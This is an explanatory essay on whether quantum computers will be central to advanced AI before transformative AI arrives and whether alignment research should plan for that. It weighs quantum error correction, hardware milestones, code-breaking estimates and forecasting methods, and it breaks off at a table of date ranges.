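# Will quantum computing be a core part of advanced AI before transformative AI arrives, and should alignment research plan for it?

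## Quantum computers, transformative AI and the three conditions

A quantum computer calculates with physical systems, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits, whose quantum behaviour engineers can control. For a few kinds of problem, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, it would need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary ("classical") computer. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Since 2019 a few alignment researchers have asked whether the first transformative AI systems might depend on quantum computers and, if so, whether the field should plan its work around that.

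The answer depends on three conditions, each of which takes a little physics to judge. Useful quantum hardware must arrive before transformative AI, it must become central to how advanced AI works, and this must change which alignment research is worth doing.

### Amplitudes, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be negative or imaginary as well as positive, and the chance of seeing an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size. A qubit with two nonzero amplitudes is in superposition. Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), and describing n qubits takes 2^n, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

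Measuring qubits in a superposition yields a single random outcome and destroys the superposition. The probability of each outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If a million candidate answers are in an equal superposition and only one is right, measuring has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, which is no better than guessing at random. A quantum computer therefore can't simply try every answer at once and report the best one, as popular accounts tend to suggest. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* traces most later confusion to this misconception.

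Quantum computers are useful because of interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. The smallest example needs one qubit and one operation, the Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1 with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and turns 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying the gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. If the gate is applied twice before measuring, there are two routes to each outcome. The amplitudes for the routes to 0 add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and those for the routes to 1 add up to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The result is therefore always 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time leaves the result just as random.

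A quantum algorithm applies this trick on a large scale, using a sequence of operations that makes the contributions to wrong answers cancel and the contributions to the right answer add up. The designer has to arrange this without knowing the right answer, which is possible only where the problem has a mathematical structure to exploit. Peter Shor found such a structure for factoring in 1994. For the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of many cities), almost all experts believe that no quantum method will be fast. *The Physical and Contextual Limits of Quantum Speedup* (2026) also identifies interference as the useful resource. A query to a quantum computer prepares one state, and the algorithm works when interference makes the states for different answers distinguishable.

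There is therefore no general answer to how many times faster a quantum computer is. Where it has an advantage, its running time grows more slowly with the size of the input than a classical computer's does. On small inputs, it is typically slower and more expensive than a laptop.

### Copying, errors and logical qubits

Programmers routinely pause a classical program, copy its memory and inspect the copy. They can't do this with a quantum computer, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. To see why, suppose a device could copy any qubit. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a superposition separately and add the results. So if the qubit has amplitude a on 0 and b on 1, the device must produce amplitude a on 00 and b on 11. But two copies of the qubit would have amplitude a² on 00, b²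 on 11, and ab on each of 01 and 10. These match only when a or b is zero, in which case the qubit was just an ordinary bit. Most of the worry about quantum computers in alignment comes from this theorem and from the fact that measuring a superposition destroys it. Together, they mean that nobody can efficiently read what a quantum computer is doing while it runs.

The same two facts make errors hard to repair. Stray fields and heat constantly disturb qubits, a process called decoherence. A classical engineer could protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, but a qubit's state can't be copied, and measuring it disturbs it. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) describes another method. Engineers spread the information of one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits. They entangle these with auxiliary qubits (link them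 so that neither group has a complete description of its own), then measure only the auxiliaries. The results, called syndromes, contain information about the errors but none about the data. A classical computer repeatedly decodes them into corrections while the calculation runs.

This works only if the physical qubits are good enough to begin with. For the surface code, the best-studied design, *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) derives a bound on the logical error rate:

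P(logical error) ≤ O(d³) × (ε/ε₀)^(d/2)

Here ε is the physical error rate, ε₀ is a threshold, and d is the code distance, roughly the number of physical errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit undetectably. If ε is a tenth of ε₀, each increase of d by two shrinks the second factor tenfold, while d³ grows slowly. If ε is above ε₀, the bound guarantees no protection, however many qubits one adds.

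The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the error-correcting code. Bravyi, Cross and Yoder (2023), in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, presented a newer code that would preserve 12 logical qubits with 288 physical ones, at a physical error rate of 0.1%. They estimated that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 physical qubits for the same protection. That is about 250 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 24 for the newer code, so a physical qubit count alone is not enough to work out how many logical qubits a machine can support.

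A calculation of a billion steps will in practice never finish without an error if each step fails one time in a thousand. If each step fails one time in ten billion, about 90% of runs will. Troyer and colleagues accordingly expect quantum computers to start being useful at 100 or more qubits with error rates around 10⁻¹⁰, and expect large-scale chemistry and code-breaking to need over 1,000 qubits at 10⁻¹⁵ or better. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, November 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, a Quantinuum processor. Taken at face value, that is about 50,000 times too high for even the 10⁻¹⁰ threshold, but the comparison is rough because experimenters variously count failures per operation, per correction cycle or per run.

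### Where the question comes from

In August 2019 Jaime Sevilla, then a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Pablo Moreno, a doctoral student in quantum computing, released a paper on what quantum computing implies for alignment research. Sevilla later explained that the two had disagreed about whether current alignment work would still be useful if quantum computing became a core component of advanced AI. They ended up with a weak yes. Sevilla's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research (ABRIDGED)* (2019), trecats a quantum computer as mostly a black box that speeds up certain computations. The pair saw the main difficulty as quantum obfuscation, their term for the unreadability described above, but they thought most research agendas did not depend on reading a machine's low-level state.

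A commenter named Flodorner suggested that quantum expertise might help people choose between lines of alignment work, even if no single line needs it, by helping to forecast when advanced AI will arrive and which kind will dominate. The paper had not settled this point. Sevilla agreed, and was "medium excited" about someone checking informally which algorithms quantum computers could speed up. But Sevilla saw little sense in digging further unless researchers were fairly confident that quantum computing would be available before transformative AI and would be a core component of AI.

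Sevilla's two conditions are useful but not quite enough for a decision about research. In their 2019 paper, Sevilla and Moreno supposed that quantum computing was central to advanced AI and still concluded that alignment researchers could mostly carry on as before. If they are right, both conditions could hold and a research director would have no reason to do anything differently. The decision therefore also depends on a third condition, that a quantum core changes which research is worth doing.

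### Multiplying the conditions

The probability that all three hold is a product:

P(hardware first) × P(core, given hardware first) × P(priorities change, given both)

The "given" clauses prevent doubt about the hardware from being counted twice. A quantum part cannot be core to the first transformative systems unless the hardware exists by then, so any overall estimate for "core" already includes that doubt. As an invented example, if there is a 20% chance that the hardware comes first and, if it does, a 10% chance that it becomes core, the chance of both is 2%. Someone who correctly estimates the overall chance of "core" at 2% and then multiplies by the 20% for hardware gets 0.4%, a fifth of the correct figure.

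Quantum hardware arrives before transformative AI mostly in futures where transformative AI is late. In those futures, classical methods have presumably hit some obstacle, engineers have had more years to learn what quantum computers are good for, and demand for a new kind of hardware is greater. If the hardware does come first, the chance that quantum computing becomes a core part of advanced AI could therefore be well above an estimate based on present AI systems. An opposing effect is that AI is already useful for designing quantum computers, so fast AI progress may also bring the hardware forward, and the two dates are not independent.

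The last factor has to be conditional for a similar reason. Assuming that a quantum core exists means assuming that it does a particular job, and a core that simulates materials would raise different alignment problems from one that searches over plans. If the core arrives late, alignment research will also have moved on from today's agendas, perhaps to methods that a quantum component would disrupt more, or less.

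Each factor is a probability, so the product cannot exceed the smallest of the three. If one is tiny, there is no point in estimating the other two precisely. If the chance that priorities would change is 25%, the invented figures give a 0.5% chance that all three conditions hold. But such numbers are meaningless until each condition has a test that two people could apply and get the same answer.

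### Condition one: which hardware, and before what

"Useful quantum hardware" covers machines that differ by many orders of magnitude. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. A single logical qubit that outlives the best of the physical qubits in it.
2. Hundreds of logical qubits that can run a full set of operations under continuous error correction.
3. A code-breaking machine, able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number (the kind of number that protects much internet traffic) within 24 hours.
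4. A machine useful for AI, meaning one that does some part of an AI system's work better or more cheaply than classical chips could.

Google's hardware has reached level one. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a distance-7 logical qubit that kept its state for 291 microseconds, compared with 119 for its best physical qubit. However, the experiment only stored the state and did not compute with it.

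Claims about level two need some care because researchers now use "logical qubit" for demonstrations with only some of the ingredients, as Troyer and colleagues complain. They propose reserving "scalable logical qubit" for one that repeated correction sustains throughout a computation, that supports every operation an algorithm could need, whose error rate falls predictably as physical qubits are added, and that has a credible path to hundreds or thousands of copies. Fifty logical qubits that fail this definition are closer to fifty instances of level one. Level two is now a procurement target. In *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing*, Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2026) want the US Department of Energy to deploy machines by 2028 with at least 100 logical qubits and 10,000 to 100,000 "hard" operations, the kind that error-correcting codes make resource-intensive. Later machines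 would have 1,000 to 10,000 logical qubits and perform one to ten billion hard operations, which is about the scale that code-breaking requires.

Level three has the sharpest definition, but estimates of how many physical qubits it needs keep changing. In 2019 the standard estimate was about 20 million to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered this to under a million, but with a runtime of up to a week, which exceeds the 24-hour limit. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives under 100,000 qubits for a month's run, or 400,000 for one day. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), which assumes the older surface code, estimates 2.66 days with a million qubits and 16.2 hours with 3.18 million. All of these estimates are for machines that nobody has built, and they depend heavily on the type of hardware. In the Pinnacle estimates,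 a million qubits take eight hours at one set of parameters and up to three months at the slower speeds typical of trapped ions.

Reaching level three does not imply level four. Factoring suits a quantum computer unusually well because the input is a single 2,048-bit number, the output is even smaller, and interference can exploit the problem's structure. AI systems mostly do fairly simple arithmetic on very large amounts of data. Bennink and colleagues expect a useful quantum subroutine to take more than 10,000 cycles, on a machine running at under 100,000 cycles a second, and to return between 10 and 1,000 bits. Each call would therefore take at least a tenth of a second, and the machine would return at most 10,000 bits a second, about the speed of an early-1990s modem. It might also need as much as 50 petaflops of classical computing (50 million billion operations a second) for error correction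 alone.

There is no agreed specification for level four. The most sensible criterion is that a computation's value should exceed its cost, which is the test that DARPA, the US defence research agency, applies to quantum computers in general. In AI, whether a quantum computer meets this criterion depends as much on the task as on the machine. Level four also might not come after level three, since someone could find a valuable use for a smaller machine. A date for code-breaking therefore cannot simply be used as a date for usefulness in AI.

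"Hardware first" means that the hardware arrives before transformative AI, so it also depends on how that term is defined. Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most readers imagined a much smaller change. To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the industrial revolution had a larger effect than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

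This definition captures what matters, but it makes it hard to say when transformative AI arrives. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives an example in which the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring about such a transition if AI progress stopped there, and the AI of 2026 would take one. The 2026 systems would cause the transition, but the 2025 systems were already capable of it, so it is unclear which year transformative AI arrived. The date also depends on things outside the AI, such as how fast firms and governments adopt it.

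A forecaster therefore has to choose and state a proxy, a narrower milestone that stands in for transformative AI. A good proxy tracks what people care about, is concrete enough to forecast, and depends only on what the AI systems can do. These demands conflict. For example, "Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers" is reasonably clear, but the world would probably have changed beyond recognition before machines mastered the last task. The choice of proxy can reverse the verdict on condition one, even between people who agree about every fact. If a lenient milestone is reached in 2029 and a strict one in 2045 (invented dates again), a quantum computer that arrives in 2036 is too late for the first but well before the second.

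The hardware must also arrive some time before the AI milestone. A quantum computer that starts work a month before the milestone meets the condition as worded, but it could not plausibly have shaped the AI in question. A usable version of the condition therefore needs a hardware level, an AI milestone and a minimum gap between them, for instance "a level-four machine is in operation at least two years before AI systems can do most of the work of AI researchers".

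### Condition two: a test for "core"

There are four possibilities for the role of quantum hardware in transformative AI. It could have no role. It could be a research tool that helps people develop AI but isn't part of the finished system. It could be a subroutine, meaning that an otherwise classical program sends a step to a quantum computer and gets back a classical answer. Or it could be a core component, without which the system would lose most of the capability that makes it transformative.

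How closely a quantum part is connected to a classical computer does not determine its role in the system. Bennink and colleagues distinguish quantum computers that run independently of a classical supercomputer, those that take occasional jobs from a classical control program, and those that exchange data with it continuously, as a graphics chip does. A system of the second kind could send only one request an hour over the internet and still be unable to function without the reply, while a tightly connected system might work well with the quantum part switched off. In *Quantum Computing*, a longer report for philanthropists, Sevilla expected quantum routines to remain isolated subroutines, a service that programmers need not think about. The report left open whether there would ever be an "actual quantum agent" or only a classical agent that uses quantum services.

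A quantum component is core to an AI system if the system depends on it. To test this, competent engineers would replace the component with the best classical substitute they could build on the same budget, then retrain whatever needs retraining. The component was core if the rebuilt system keeps less than half of the capability that defines the AI milestone. The test needs a substitute because nearly every part would count as core if it were simply removed, just as a car won't start without a two-dollar fuse. Suppose a system completes 60% of some set of research tasks. The quantum component was a helpful subroutine if the rebuilt classical version completes 55%, and core if it completes 10%.

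Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) ran a small version of this experiment in *Better than classical?*. They tested 12 popular quantum machine learning models on 160 small datasets, simulating circuits of up to 18 qubits on classical computers, and found that standard classical models did better overall. They then removed every entangling operation from three of the better quantum neural networks, which left models that a classical computer can easily simulate. The strongest of the three, a hybrid with a quantum circuit in place of one layer of an ordinary network, performed just as well without entanglement. The other two got worse, one of them only to some extent. Bowles and colleagues leave open whether a better design without entanglement would have matched the originals, which is why the test has to allow for rebuilding the model. They also warn that results on small datasets are weak evidence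 about large ones, so the experiment supports the method more than it supports any forecast.

They would like such removals to become standard practice, for a reason that applies to AI generally. Researchers usually compare a new quantum model with a classical one, and selective publication can easily make the quantum model look better. In one of their simulations, 100 researchers each tried 20 quantum models and published only the best. The quantum models were designed to be worse, averaging 0.55 against 0.65 for the classical ones, but the published quantum models averaged 0.74.

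The removal test also helps assess confident predictions on the other side. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026), the latter of whom leads Google's quantum laboratory, predict that advanced AIs will use quantum computation. They argue largely that access to a quantum computer would make an AI system more valuable by letting it do things it otherwise couldn't, such as factor large numbers or find better solutions to hard optimisation problems. That may well be true, but it doesn't make quantum computing a core part of AI. An AI that could no longer factor 2,048-bit numbers, for example, would lose very little of what would let it transform an economy. Spiropulu and Neven also describe quantum computers as programmable laboratories that produce training data for chemistry models. Once trained, such a model runs on ordinary chips and works just as well without the quantum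 computer, which is therefore a research tool. It could still help transformative AI arrive sooner, but the three-part product doesn't include that effect, so it needs a separate estimate.

The test would be harder to apply if a quantum computer did part of the training itself, rather than supplying data for it. The finished system might be wholly classical and look like an ordinary model, even though nobody could inspect some of the computation that shaped it. The cleanest solution is to apply the test to both the running system and the process that trained it, and to say which result one is quoting.

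### Condition three: naming the research that would change

The last condition is the easiest to leave vague, because almost any new technology would raise new safety questions. A stricter version starts from a list of actual alignment projects. Suppose a well-informed funder learned for certain that the first two conditions would hold. If the funder would not start, stop or substantially resize any project as a result, the last condition fails, even if quantum computing raises interesting new safety questions.

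A quantum core could make alignment research harder or easier. It might spoil methods that depend on inspecting a system's internal state, which is the danger Sevilla and Moreno had in mind. But if researchers could expect a quantum core, they might be able to make assumptions about advanced AI that simplify alignment. Sevilla calls this the biggest caveat to the negative conclusion. Either effect counts only if it changes research people would do now. A project that can wait without loss until a level-four machine is running is no reason to plan for one today.

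## Estimating when useful quantum computers will exist

At the end of 2026, quantum hardware was between levels one and two. Google and Quantinuum had built logical qubits that outperformed the physical qubits inside them, but nobody had run a long calculation on hundreds of logical qubits with continuous error correction. Forecasters estimate how long the remaining steps will take using past hardware trends, expert surveys, company plans, or models that compare hardware growth with what code-breaking requires. Their central estimates for when a code-breaking machine will exist range from the late 2030s to the 2050s or later.

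### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios has the lowest error rates. Its 98 qubits are trapped barium ions, and any ion can interact with any other, as Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Helios*. Qubits on Google's and IBM's chips interact only with their neighbours, so a program needs extra operations to bring distant qubits together, and each extra operation can fail.

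Helios produced the 0.0005% failure rate that Hughes reported. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit in 73 of its physical qubits, checked it for errors 20 times and then read it out. Three of 29,000 runs failed, or about five failures per million rounds of checking. Smaller versions of the code, with distances 3 and 5, failed about 550 and 38 times per million rounds, so each increase of two in distance cut the error rate roughly twelvefold. If that continued to distance 17, the failure rate would drop below 10⁻¹⁰ per round, about the rate at which Troyer and colleagues expect quantum computers to become useful. Each logical qubit would then take 433 physical qubits, so a hundred logical qubits would take about 43,000, and Helios has 98. Three failures are also weak evidence for such a long extrapolation.

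Computing with a logical qubit is harder than storing one. Lavasani and colleagues measured about 7 failures per 100,000 for the easy operations at distance 5, compared with roughly 80 per 100,000 for a two-qubit operation on bare ions. The distance-7 version of that test would not fit on the machine. The hard operations usually use up special "magic" states, which engineers prepare separately. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that Google had used magic state cultivation, a less resource-intensive way of preparing these states, on its Willow chip. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*, the experiment used 54 of Willow's 105 qubits and cut errors about fortyfold, to roughly one bad state in 10,000. That is still too many for factoring a 2,048-bit number, which takes hundreds of millions of hard operations.

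On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum announced a calculation that included hard operations, with graphics chips decoding errors quickly enough to steer the computer while it ran. At seven points, the program's next step depended on a decoded measurement. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) describes a separate test in which this decoding reduced the logical error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. Even at the lower rate, a program with a few hundred such layers would very likely fail.

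In July, IBM (2026) announced that its researchers and the University of Chicago had run 70 logical qubits through 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 hard ones in about 15 minutes. IBM called this error correction, and Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, called the processor an error-corrected machine. But the primary paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a weaker method called post-selection, in which the researchers used extra qubits to detect errors and threw away every run where they found one. The current version of the paper covers a revised experiment in which 12 qubits checked 64 others and about one run in 2,600 passed. If a calculation twice as long passed at the square of that rate, one run in nearly seven million would survive. Martiel and colleagues say that detection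 alone can't scale indefinitely.

The task was to draw samples from a distribution that classical computers supposedly can't reproduce, and it has no use beyond that. Other researchers then simulated the original 70-qubit experiment in about 159 GPU-hours on H100s, a common AI chip. An eight-chip server could do this in under a day. Martiel and colleagues responded by joining the ends of their chain of qubits into a ring, which blocks that simulation method.

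Quantinuum's largest logical-qubit counts should be read with the same care. Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, encoded 94 logical qubits in 96 physical ones, using a code that can detect one error but not correct it. They also ran 48 logical qubits in a code that does correct errors, and saw no logical error in thousands of runs. However, they discarded runs with errors the code could detect but not fix, which left 62% after one round of correction. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would survive ten rounds. Dasu and colleagues argue that this kind of post-selection still scales, because larger codes need it less. In a smaller test, raising the code distance from 2 to 4 increased the share of runs surviving each round from 94.5% to 97.2%.

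Neutral-atom machines, which hold atoms in place with lasers, are among the largest by raw qubit count. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, lists a 1,180-atom array at Atom Computing and a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra with up to 96 logical qubits. The largest superconducting chip it lists is IBM's Condor, with 1,121 qubits.

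Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) compare these different machines on a common scale in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*. They ran random programs of increasing size and scored each machine by the number of operations in the largest program it completed accurately enough. Willow scored 216, an IBM chip 204 and Helios 1,504. When they encoded Helios's qubits in a simple error-correcting code, its score fell to 40, on four logical qubits. They chose that code for its simplicity and expect better codes to give much higher scores. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would require a score of about 250 million.

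### Extrapolating past progress

Jaime Sevilla, whose 2019 work with Moreno raised the alignment question, also attempted an early statistical forecast of quantum hardware. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined a machine's qubit count and error rate into one number, the "generalised logical qubit". This is roughly how many high-quality logical qubits the machine could support with the surface code, and it can be a fraction. In their approximation, a surface code of distance d has a logical error rate of

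p_L ≈ √10 × p × (p/p_th)^((d−1)/2)

where p is the error rate of a physical two-qubit operation and p_th, about 0.01, is the threshold. Solving for d gives the distance needed to reach a target p_L. Each logical qubit takes (2d − 1)² physical ones, so the result is

logical qubits = physical qubits × [4 log(√10 p/p_L) / log(p_th/p) + 1]⁻²

Sevilla and Riedel set p_L at 10⁻¹⁸. For a million physical qubits with p = 0.001, the first logarithm (in base 10) is 15.5 and the second is 1. The bracket is then 4 × 15.5 + 1 = 63, so each logical qubit requires 63² = 3,969 physical qubits, and the machine supports about 250 logical qubits. With p = 0.0001, the logarithms are 14.5 and 2, and the bracket is 30, so each logical qubit requires 900 physical qubits, and the machine supports about 1,100. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore adds more logical qubits than quadrupling the number of physical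 qubits would.

To turn this into dates, they gathered 39 data points on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020. They kept only the record qubit counts and record error rates, and fitted an exponential trend to each. They then refitted the trends to 1,000 random resamplings of the data to get a range of dates. One generalised logical qubit, their marker for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, would arrive between 2026 and 2033 with 90% confidence. The 4,100 they thought code-breaking needed would arrive between 2039 and 2058, with a median of 2050. They therefore gave each milestone less than a 5% chance of arriving before the start of its range. (Their conclusion gives 2024 instead of 2026 for fault tolerance, apparently by mistake.) They considered the model optimistic, partly because error rates may not keep falling exponentially. It also rested on very little data, since a typical resampling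 contained 11 record qubit counts and six record error rates.

The first of these forecasts was correct by its own metric. Even with an error rate of 0.001, Willow's 105 qubits amount to 0.026 generalised logical qubits. Helios is an ion machine and so outside the forecast, but it would score only about 0.03. The forecast looks too pessimistic, however, if Google's 2024 logical qubit counts as a proof of concept for error correction, as many people would say it does. The two assessments differ because the metric uses a target error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times stricter than the 10⁻¹⁵ that Troyer and colleagues associate with code-breaking. With a target of 10⁻¹⁰ instead, a million physical qubits at p = 0.001 would count as about 1,040 logical qubits rather than 250. The forecast was reasonable for large, nearly perfect machines but a poor guide to when error correction would first work.

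The formula also predates the newer codes. It assumes a distance-7 logical qubit takes 169 physical qubits, yet Google fitted one on a 105-qubit chip. The code from Bravyi and colleagues gives the same protection as the surface code with about a tenth of the qubits, and Quantinuum's December calculation used one that encodes eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. Such codes require connections between distant qubits, which are easy to make with ions and atoms but difficult to build on a chip.

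The code-breaking forecast runs to 2039, but the estimated number of qubits needed has already fallen. At an error rate of 0.001, 4,100 generalised logical qubits would take about 16 million physical ones. By 2025, the best estimate for the same error rate was under a million. That saves four doublings of the qubit count, or between four and ten years if counts double every 1 to 2.5 years. However, qubit counts have stopped growing. Condor and the 1,180-atom array both date from 2023, and Gershteyn and Alber still listed them as the largest machines in June 2026. Engineers have focused on reducing errors instead. On balance, the forecast's probability of less than 5% for code-breaking before 2039 now looks too low.

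Proctor and colleagues tried a more direct extrapolation, using estimates of how older machines would have scored on their benchmark. Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's about every 2.1. At those rates, Quantinuum's Helios would reach 250 million around 2050, after some 17 more doublings, and IBM would reach it just before 2070, after 20. But these are trends for machines without error correction, whose physical error rates would eventually cap their scores. Error correction is supposed to make scores rise faster. In one of Proctor and colleagues' projections, a machine with up to 10,000 well-connected qubits scores about 10,000 without error correction and up to 2.2 million with it. That is still a hundred times too low for code-breaking, but the gain equals more than a decade of progress at Quantinuum's past rate. The extrapolated dates are best read as estimates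 for the case where error correction doesn't work as planned.

### Asking experts

Experts can allow for such a break, but they show less of their reasoning. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts on behalf of the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation. On average, the experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15.

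These ranges come from how the survey records answers and are not margins of error. Respondents choose a broad band of likelihood instead of giving a number, and the low and high figures come from reading all the bands pessimistically or optimistically. On the pessimistic reading, the chance reaches 50% just before 2040, and on the optimistic one just after 2035. The survey doesn't show which reading is closer to what the experts think.

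With 26 respondents, a single expert who moves from 30% to 70% shifts the average by 1.5 points, so changes of a few points between editions mean little. The choice of respondents could matter more, because people who answer surveys about the quantum threat mostly build or study quantum computers, and few people spend a career on a technology they expect to fail.

The experts also thought that the timeline had accelerated since earlier editions. Some of the rise in their ten-year estimates is automatic, because the ten-year period ends a year later in each new edition. Between the ten-year and 15-year horizons, the average chance increases by more than four percentage points a year, so a panel that never changed its mind about dates would report a rise of about that size in every annual survey.

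In the 2019 edition, which Sevilla and Riedel quote, half of the experts already thought a code-breaking machine likely or highly likely by 2035. In the latest edition, the average probability for roughly the same date was at most 49%. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of experts and the other is an average probability, but it gives little sign that experts expect the machine much sooner than they did six years earlier, despite the hardware progress since. The recent acceleration may be mostly a recovery from a more cautious period.

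### Company roadmaps and outside checks

Companies give the earliest dates. IBM plans to deliver a machine called Starling in 2029 that will run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. Quantinuum aims to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, before any competitor delivers one. The Department of Energy blueprint targets 100 logical qubits by 2028, which shows that some government scientists consider dates like these realistic enough to plan purchases around.

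If Starling works as described, it will reach level two but not level three. The factoring program that Proctor and colleagues used for their target needs 1,399 logical qubits and 700 million hard operations. Starling would have about a seventh as many qubits and could perform at most 100 million operations of any kind.

IBM has a mixed record on its roadmap. It delivered Condor in 2023, as planned, but dropped its 2022 plan to build a processor with more than 4,000 qubits by 2025 in favour of smaller chips with lower error rates. The chip in the 70-logical-qubit experiment has 156 qubits. Dropping the larger processor was probably the right engineering decision, but it shows that a company can meet most of its near-term targets while changing the distant ones, which matter more here. IBM says that Loon, an experimental processor, contains all the key components for fault tolerance. That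 is encouraging, but the hard part of Starling is making thousands of these components work together for 100 million operations.

Companies also have money at stake. Quantinuum's shares trade on the Nasdaq, and Proctor and colleagues warn that the cost of these machines creates strong incentives for hype. They calculate that companies promising scientifically transformative machines in the early 2030s would need to progress four times as fast as the historical trend. Error correction could speed up progress that much, but it has not yet done so on any machine they tested.

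The most useful outside check is DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which tests whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than they cost. Companies first describe the machine they want to build, then defend a detailed development plan, and finally submit hardware for government teams to test. The reviewers see confidential designs and have no shares to sell, so passing all three stages is much stronger evidence than a company's roadmap. But passing an early stage shows only that the reviewers found no fatal flaw in the plan. DARPA set 2033 as a deadline and has not forecast that anyone will meet it.

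### Hardware growth against a falling requirement

A bottom-up model estimates when a machine will have enough qubits to break codes by comparing the number needed with the number machines are projected to have. This avoids both company optimism and expert intuition. Published estimates for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number show that the number of qubits needed has fallen quickly. The last column multiplies qubits by hours as a rough measure of total work.

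| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate of 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) | under 1 million | about 5 days | under 120 million |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), smaller machine | 1 million | 2.66 days | 64 million |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), larger machine | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours | 52 million |
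| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | 400,000 | 1 day | 10 million |

Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed fell twentyfold, but the total work fell by only about a quarter. Most of the reduction in qubits came from letting a smaller machine run for longer. This still brings a first demonstration closer, because qubits are the scarce resource. The *Pinnacle* estimate meets level three's 24-hour limit and cuts the total work more than tenfold, but it depends on one of the denser codes and on connections that nobody has yet built at that scale.

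Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin among other things, may be broken before RSA because it uses shorter keys. Gershteyn and Alber cite a 2026 estimate from Google, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford that breaking Bitcoin's curve would take under 500,000 physical qubits and 70 to 90 million hard operations. RSA needs roughly ten times as many operations. A 2022 estimate for breaking the same curve within an hour was 317 million qubits, so the time limit and the assumptions about hardware can change the estimate several hundredfold.

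Gershteyn and Alber combine these factors in a simulation of thousands of random futures. Across these futures, the largest machine's qubit count doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, and the requirement halves every 4 to 20 years. They also add a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and making them work together as a fault-tolerant computer.

As a rough calculation, going from 1,200 qubits to the 400,000 in the *Pinnacle* estimate takes a little over eight doublings. That takes until about 2034 at the fastest rate and about 2047 at the slowest. Adding the shortest delay to the first date and the longest to the second gives 2036 and 2059. The full simulation, which allows for a much wider range of requirements, centres on 2052. Gershteyn and Alber read expert surveys as centring on 2038 to 2040.

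Gershteyn and Alber combine the two with equal weight and get about a one-in-six chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, with an 80% range of 2032 to 2060. They advise against quoting the median, near 2046, because it falls in the dip between the combined distribution's two humps and is therefore one of the less likely dates. Equal weighting also has little justification. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three quarters raises the chance by 2035 from 8% to 24%.

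The physics half of the model probably overestimates both the delay in turning qubits into a working computer and the growth in qubit counts. The 2-to-12-year delay assumes that engineers get enough qubits first and then start this work. In practice they are doing the two together, and Helios already shows strong error suppression with fewer than 100 qubits, which favors the short end of the range. But qubit counts haven't grown since 2023, while the model assumes they double every 1 to 2.5 years. The model also leaves out any help that AI gives to quantum research.

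### A date range for each hardware level

No method is reliable enough to use alone. The following ranges are judgements that do not yet allow for AI speeding up the work. Each 80% range leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

| Level | 80% range | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A logical qubit that outlives its best physical qubit | reached in 2024 | n/a |
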